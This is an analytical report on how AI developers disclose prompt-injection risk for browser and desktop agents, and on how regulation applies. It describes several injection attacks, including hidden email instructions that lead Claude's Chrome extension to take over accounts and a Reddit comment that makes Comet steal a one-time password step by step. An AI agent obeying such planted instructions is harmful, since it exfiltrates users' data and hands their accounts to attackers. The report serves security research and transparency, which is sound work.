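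Developers write a separate warning for each product, but a weakness can spread through the parts and design choices that products share. Before a launch, a developer could check every unresolved report about related products and fix each problem or mention it in the new warning. OpenAI has a similar problem with defences. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger pointed out that not every developer at OpenAI may know about the company's protection against leaks through web addresses, so some products might not use it. A security team therefore has to look at attacks on a developer's older products as well as the warning for the new one.

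### Anthropic's account of what it missed

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that within days of PromptArmor's post, Anthropic confirmed that it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine. In May 2026, Anthropic explained the failure in *How we contain Claude across products*, under a heading that began "Risk we missed". It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but by approving its own address, it had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now suggests treating each approved address as permission to use every function available there.

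The fix resembles the one Rehberger had suggested. A proxy inside the virtual machine inspects traffic to Anthropic and passes only requests that carry the session's own credentials, so it rejects an attacker's key even when Claude has followed the attacker's instructions. Anthropic put the check there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

Anthropic openly called the failure "our most consequential incident" and blamed a component it had built itself, while the established security software around it had held up. But Rehberger had reported the route before Cowork's release, so "missed" understates the lapse. Anthropic mentioned only "a third-party disclosure" involving Cowork and left out his report. It also did not say whether it had fixed the chat version of Claude, where he found the weakness.

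Anthropic also claimed that the model's own defences could not have helped because there was "nothing anomalous" for them to catch. It made the same claim about an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out stored credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The claim is convincing for the exercise, since the instructions came from the user, but less convincing for the approved address, because Claude sometimes detected something wrong. Rehberger's attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because an access key in a document looked suspicious, and he had to rework the attack before it became reliable.

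In the same account, Anthropic argued that workers without technical skills shouldn't have to judge an agent's commands. It marked reliance on the user as not applicable to Cowork. Yet Cowork's safety page still includes the advice about suspicious actions.

Another permitted route turned out to leak data in July 2026. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul got Claude's chat to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that the user entered or a search returned, but also let it follow links on pages it had already opened. A malicious site could therefore learn about the user from the links Claude chose. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It paid no bounty and has since fixed the problem.

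### From one email to several accounts

*Claude in Chrome: From alert(1) to Full Account Takeover*, by the security company Zenity, demonstrates an attack on Claude's Chrome extension that uses a single email. The user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions that made Claude run the attacker's program in the browser, where it could act with the user's existing logins. Claude still delivered the summary, but the program copied the inbox and gave the attacker access to every file in the user's Google Drive, which would continue even after a password change. It also captured codes and login links arriving in Gmail, which let the attacker take over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts.

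Anthropic's August 2025 post had already described an attack using a malicious email. The user in that example lost some messages, while the user in Zenity's attack lost control of accounts unrelated to the request. Anthropic now warns on the extension's safety page that an email could contain invisible text instructing Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements. The example on OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, a password reset code stolen from Gmail, is closer to Zenity's attack.

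Anthropic had said Claude would ask for confirmation before sharing personal data, but Zenity reported that its attack also worked in "ask before acting" mode. Claude could run code on a page without getting approval for the site. The attack needed the user to approve a plan before it could reach Google Drive, but the plan looked like ordinary help with email and files.

Zenity sent Anthropic its first report on 27 December 2025, nine days after the extension opened to all paid plans, and reported the account takeovers on 12 January 2026. The first report was closed as "informative", and Anthropic ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme. Three months earlier, Anthropic had told Rehberger that data theft of the kind he had found was in scope. Zenity did not state Anthropic's reasons.

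In August 2026 Zenity wrote that the weaknesses persisted, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described them as unpatched. Anthropic's results from the same month show almost no successful attacks on its newest models in the extension. Both accounts could be accurate, because Zenity did not name the model it had attacked or report a rerun with the latest safeguards, and the collection of attacks that Anthropic replayed may not have included anything like Zenity's. Anthropic could settle whether Zenity's attack still works by running it on the current extension and publishing the result.

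Zenity also hijacked OpenAI's Atlas browser with a comment planted on X. In one case, Atlas sent phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, it filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas could not press the final purchase button, so it had Amazon's AI assistant place the order. OpenAI acknowledged the report in January 2026. According to SecurityWeek, the attack is hard to patch because it uses the browser's intended ability to read pages and act on other sites.

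Other researchers took control of Claude's extension through ordinary software flaws. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* described a flaw that let any website send commands to Claude, which has since been patched. LayerX found that other browser extensions could also send it commands, and that Anthropic's first patch was incomplete. Attack rates for hidden instructions don't measure the risk from flaws like these, because the attacker doesn't need Claude to mistake a page or an email for the user's instructions.

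### How much the demonstrations prove

A demonstration shows that an attack was possible against one version of a product, but not how often it would succeed. The only reported success rates for these attacks are the two for the restructuring email. The public also mostly sees the attempts that worked. Rehberger and Radware described many of their failures, but PromptArmor and Zenity did not say how many attempts they needed.

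Researchers choose their targets, and security companies benefit from alarming results, so the number of published attacks on a product is not a reliable measure of its safety. Radware promoted its own protection product alongside its findings. Zenity announced $125 million in funding the same week it published its attacks, according to CTech. These incentives are not a good reason to dismiss the findings, since OpenAI fixed the flaw Radware reported and Anthropic rebuilt part of Cowork after PromptArmor's findings.

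Good documentation may also attract attacks. Rehberger could go straight to the approved address because Anthropic had published the list. If Anthropic had kept the list private, the weakness would still have existed but might have taken longer to find. The demonstrations therefore don't show that documented features are more dangerous than others. Zenity also attacked Comet, Perplexity's browser, using a calendar invitation to reach local files and a password manager.

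Neither these researchers nor the press coverage of their work reports a real user who lost data or money to such an attack. Radware told The Record that it had not seen criminals use its method (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). Syracuse University's security advice page, *Claude Cowork*, mentions real incidents in which Cowork deleted files, but those were accidents. OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail. That suggests some succeed, but OpenAI did not say whether any had harmed a customer.

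The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that there have been none. Radware's attack showed the user nothing, and Zenity's produced the summary the user had asked for. Anthropic acknowledged that when a hidden instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Its servers also could not distinguish an upload by a hijacked Cowork from any other customer's, so even Anthropic may be unable to count past thefts. A user whose loan estimate was sent to an attacker's account in January 2026 might have learned of the theft only when the attacker used the data.

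## How rare such disclosures are and why these launches made them

Rehberger found the weak point in Claude's sandbox by reading a list that Anthropic had published. Most developers of AI agents give outsiders far less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 leading agents by 31 December 2025.

### What the AI Agent Index found

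The researchers chose the 30 agents from 95 candidates. An agent had to handle general tasks with little supervision and be usable by people who can't program. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a prominent company. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its safety tests, and a second researcher checked every entry. They worked from public documents and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter replied.

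| What the researchers recorded | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Documented defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Published scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |

The four agents with system cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be generous, because elsewhere the paper describes only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. Its entry for Claude Code relies on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic also used in other products. The AI Agent Index (2025) website includes three Gemini products in its list of 30 agents, but none under the name Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. By the strictest reading,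 only ChatGPT agent among the 30 had its own card.

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, making 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of them, including 66% of the entries for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives slightly different shares and puts browser agents highest, at 64%. By either count, developers published little safety information about browser agents, which most easily combine a user's logins with pages written by strangers.

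Leon Staufer, who led the study, told the university that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by documenting the language model but not the agent built on it. A company that builds an agent on another company's model can cite that model's card without having tested its own product.

Evidence of testing can also be too thin to use. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but the researchers found no account of the method or the results. Perplexity, an AI search company, had published research on detecting prompt injection, but the researchers found no safety results for its browser, Comet, which they rated among the most autonomous agents in the Index.

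The Index has important limits for judging these launches. It excluded limited pre-releases, and its 95 candidates did not include Claude for Chrome, one of the few products with published attack rates, although Anthropic had opened it to every paid plan by 18 December 2025. Some of the extension's documentation seems to have been listed under Claude Code instead. That entry includes blocked websites and confirmations before purchases, both of which Anthropic had described for the Chrome extension.

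The Index also counted only system cards and did not grade their contents. Its count of four would therefore include a card with no prompt-injection results and leave out a launch post with detailed attack rates. This means the Index doesn't show how many developers published an attack rate. It does set an upper limit, since it found internal safety results for only five of the 30 agents. The Index also favoured large companies and popular products, and it could not include tests that developers had kept private.

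### Atlas, Chrome and Windows

Other large developers released similar features in late 2025 and documented them differently. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on 21 October, with an agent mode in preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It paused on some sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching, and users could run it logged out of their accounts. OpenAI warned that hidden instructions could make the agent steal data from logged-in sites and that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

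OpenAI gave no attack rate for Atlas and referred readers to the ChatGPT agent card from July. That card covered an agent in a remote browser, whereas Atlas worked in the user's own browser, with access to their logins and browsing history. In July, OpenAI had also listed switching off ChatGPT's memory as a safeguard, but it built memory into Atlas, and the launch post does not make clear whether agent mode could use it. The post said OpenAI had done "thousands of hours" of red-teaming, which the card's account of its prompt-injection tests did not mention, but OpenAI did not say how many involved Atlas.

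Two days after Atlas launched, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reported fears that attackers could use the browser to steal data or drain bank accounts. OpenAI had published no measurement of Atlas that could have supported or weakened those fears.

Google published its design for Chrome's agent but not its measurements. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the defences on 8 December, while the agent was still in preview. A separate model called the User Alignment Critic approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so a hidden instruction on the page cannot reach it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task, and allows a web address the agent generates only if that address is already known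 and public.

This is more detail about how the defences are structured than OpenAI or Anthropic gave for their browser agents at launch. Parker also disclosed that the first version was incomplete. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but Google had so far built only the second. Google offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaching the boundaries.

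Google's engineers also run automated attacks against the agent and use the attack success rate to check each change they make. Parker did not publish that rate. Developers that publish no rate may therefore still have measured one.

Microsoft gave the bluntest warning. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) said that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to send out data or install malware, and *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) repeated the warning. The features were off by default and available only to people testing early versions of Windows. Only an administrator could turn them on, and doing so enabled them for everyone who used the computer.

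According to Microsoft's page, agents could read and change files in six common folders, including Documents and Downloads, when the setting was on. In a later preview version, described in the page's December update, Windows asks the user before granting this access. Administrators could tell from the page which files were at risk, but not how well the agents resisted an attack, because Microsoft gave no test results.

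The table sets these launches beside those covered earlier.

| Launch | New model announced with it? | Preview? | New attack rate published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude file creation, September 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Atlas agent mode, October 2025 | No | Yes | No |
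| Windows agentic features, from October 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Google's agent in Chrome, December 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | No | Yes | No |

### Whether the law required any of this

Neither California nor the European Union required companies to publish the attack rates. Both have rules about documenting AI, but those rules apply mainly to models and concern much larger harms than the loss of someone's email.

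California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, after every launch in the table except Cowork. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it does not define "substantially modified". Retraining a model to operate a browser might qualify, while adding a new extension, connector or sandbox around an unchanged model probably would not.

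The report can also leave out prompt injection. Every frontier developer has to publish details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a listed type of incident, such as help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An injection that hijacked a huge number of agents at once could conceivably meet this definition, but an attack on one person's mailbox would not.

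A system card can serve as the Act's transparency report. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent in 2026 with a model above the computing threshold, it would have had to publish something like the card's section on biological risk, but it could have left out all four prompt-injection scores. Anthropic released Cowork eleven days after the Act took effect, without a new model. It published no attack rate with the launch, and the Act does not appear to have required it to.

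The EU's AI Act began to apply to providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, after the launch of ChatGPT agent and before that of Claude for Chrome. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The main document they must publish is a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them against attackers and manage the risks, but the Act does not require them to publish the results.

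A new feature on an existing model does not normally count as a new model in the EU. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, though the provider must still keep the documentation up to date. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice under which they send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. They must update the report if a change seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. One example in the code is giving a model access to additional tools.

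Giving a model a browser could therefore trigger an update in the EU. But the update would go to the AI Office and focus on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over the model. The companies have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce those dangers, so a user deciding whether to install an extension might never see any of it.

Under consumer-protection law, a company that calls a risky feature safe could face action for misleading its customers, but it has no general duty to publish an attack rate. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is probably not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. The Californian and European rules would do little to close the gap these researchers found, because a developer can comply by documenting its models and still publish nothing about how an agent behaves with a user's accounts.

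### New models and limited previews

OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain in their launch documents why they published rates for some features and not others. The evidence about their motives is circumstantial and consists of the timing of the launches, the wording of the documents and comparisons between a few products.

The explanation that fits the table best is the arrival of a new model. Both launches that introduced one came with attack rates, but only one of the other six did. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent in its card as "a new agentic model" and assessed it under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe harms. Much of the card covers issues that any new model raises, such as factual errors, bias and biological weapons. OpenAI was going to publish a long safety document anyway, so including prompt injection took little extra effort.

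Atlas supports this explanation. Three months after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI put a version of it into a browser with access to the user's own logins. OpenAI announced no new model and published no new card or rates. However, it presented Atlas's agent mode as a faster form of ChatGPT agent, so it may have thought the July card was enough.

A new model can't explain the Claude for Chrome disclosure, because Anthropic didn't announce one with the extension. Even when a launch includes a new model, that only explains why the developer writes a system card, not why the card includes tests of data theft through a browser. OpenAI had already run most of those tests on Operator, so it may have repeated them for ChatGPT agent out of habit. Habit doesn't explain why OpenAI published injection rates for Operator in the first place.

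Another possible reason is that being frank is less risky for a company during a preview. Few customers depend on an unfinished product, and a poor result can justify keeping the preview small. Anthropic used its attack success rates to justify limiting the Chrome pilot. Its testers could hardly have agreed to the risk without some idea of its size.

But five of the seven previews in the table launched without a new published rate. ChatGPT agent was not a limited preview, yet OpenAI published a 33% failure rate for one type of data theft. Anthropic also published results for its extension's general release, although by then the figures were no longer embarrassing.

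The size of a preview may affect whether a company publishes attack rates more than the label does. Operator and Claude for Chrome both started with small groups. Atlas's agent mode was also called a preview, but three large groups of paying subscribers could use it from the first day. OpenAI would have found a high attack rate harder to explain there, because it could not have cited a small pilot as a precaution. Windows doesn't fit this pattern, since Microsoft restricted its features to volunteer testers and still gave no figures.

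### Company policy and rivals' mistakes

Anthropic published its policy on agents, *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), three weeks before it launched Claude for Chrome. The policy has five principles, covering human control, transparency, human values, privacy and security. Anthropic mentioned these principles in the Chrome post when it described the extension's safeguards, so the policy may also have led it to publish the rates.

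The framework gives little support for this. By "transparency" Anthropic meant that users should be able to see what an agent is doing and why, and its example is the to-do list that Claude Code shows while it works. The section on security describes classifiers and monitoring, but nothing in the framework commits Anthropic to publishing its test results.

File creation is stronger evidence against the policy explanation. A policy that required attack rates for the Chrome pilot should also have required them for file creation, which launched two weeks later. Anthropic also wrote in the Chrome post that solving the safety problems would let it "share what we learn" with developers who build browser agents on its models. This is the closest it came to giving a reason for publishing. A similar reason would have applied to file creation, since other developers also build tools that run code and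 read untrusted files.

A more practical difference may be that Anthropic already had a suitable test for browser agents but perhaps no comparable test for malicious documents in a sandbox. This would also explain why Cowork had no rate at launch. But having a test doesn't guarantee publication. OpenAI had one when it released Atlas, and Google was using one for Chrome.

Anthropic returned to the subject in April 2026, writing in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that there was no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and that nobody independently verified companies' own tests. It called for developers to share more evidence about how their agents are used and where they struggle. Anthropic still presented this as a hope for the field, not a rule for its own launches, and had released Cowork three months earlier without publishing a prompt-injection rate.

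Events outside the company may have had more influence on the Chrome post. On 20 August 2025, six days before the pilot, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, described an attack on Perplexity's Comet. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it did the following:

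1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address.
2. It began a new login at a slightly altered version of Perplexity's address, which made Perplexity email a one-time password.
3. It read the password in the user's Gmail account, where the user was already logged in.
4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

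The user only had to click the summary button. Brave had reported the weakness on 25 July, and Perplexity's first fix two days later was incomplete. A second fix seemed to work, but after publishing the attack, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully solved the problem.

Anthropic was therefore about to release a browser agent just as a competitor's was in trouble. Two days before the pilot, Willison had written that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was probably "fatally flawed". A post that described only the extension's convenience would have looked careless. Anthropic wrote that other companies' browser agents were already emerging and that this made its safety work especially urgent, though it did not mention Brave or Comet.

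Six days is a short time to write 123 test cases, build new defences and test them again. Anthropic must have started the work earlier, so the Comet report is very unlikely to be why the measurements existed. The report could have affected how much space Anthropic gave them, or whether it published them. OpenAI's card does not support this explanation, because it came out eight days before Brave reported the Comet weakness to Perplexity.

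Brave's work may have had more effect on the products than on the published figures. Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, claims that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Brave had advised browser makers to keep an agent apart from ordinary browsing and to involve the user in sensitive actions. Atlas's logged-out mode and its pauses on banking sites resemble this advice. Brave had also recommended an independent check on whether each action serves the user's request. Google's User Alignment Critic does this, although Parker credits other research for the design. Sahib has an interest in making Brave's influence look large. If the claim is right, pressure from Brave led OpenAI to add safeguards to Atlas, but it did not lead OpenAI to publish an attack rate.

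### Flattering figures and legal caution

Developers might also publish attack rates when the figures make them look good. Anthropic's record mostly fits this explanation. In August and again in November 2025, it presented a higher attack rate as the baseline it had improved on.

The ChatGPT agent card includes unfavorable comparisons that a company publishing only good news would have dropped. OpenAI reported that the agent resisted both kinds of data theft less often than the version of Operator it replaced. The agent also did worse on a standard set of factual questions, answering 91.4% correctly compared with 95.4% for OpenAI's o3 model with browsing. Publishing these results looks more like routine reporting of the developer's usual tests.

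Even so, OpenAI may have cared about where the bad results appeared. It left the data-theft scores out of its launch post, which many more customers were likely to read than the card. Anthropic likewise published its high rate for Sonnet 4.6 only in another model's card. The wish to look good may affect how easily readers can find a figure more than whether a developer publishes it.

We can't test this explanation properly, because outsiders can't count the bad results that developers keep private. OpenAI may have had poor figures for Atlas or no separate figures at all. Google had figures for Chrome, but they could have been good, bad or too dependent on Google's own test to be useful to outsiders.

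Legal caution is a better explanation for the written warnings. A company is usually in a stronger position if it warned users about a danger before they were harmed. Anthropic holds users responsible for what Claude does in the browser. OpenAI told Atlas users to weigh the risks when deciding what information to give the agent, and Microsoft recommended that people understand the security implications before enabling an agent on their computer. These statements all make users responsible for part of the decision, and a company can make them without giving a percentage.

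Publishing an attack rate makes a warning clearer, which could help the developer in a dispute with a user who ignored it. But it also proves that the developer knew its product failed a certain share of tests and released it anyway. A company concerned only with liability would probably prefer general language like Anthropic's statement that the chance of an attack on Cowork is "still non-zero". Legal caution helps explain why warnings are common and published rates are rare, but it does little to explain why some companies publish rates anyway.

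The developers probably had different reasons for what they disclosed at each launch. OpenAI most likely published its assessment of ChatGPT agent as a matter of routine, because a new model called for a system card and the company could repeat its tests from Operator. Anthropic had to justify a small browser-agent pilot, had test results that showed progress, and faced a public debate about whether such agents could be safe at all. When it released file creation two weeks later, there was no comparable controversy and perhaps no existing test to use. This account fits the known dates and documents, but it is an outsider's guess, and records of the companies' internal discussions could disprove it.
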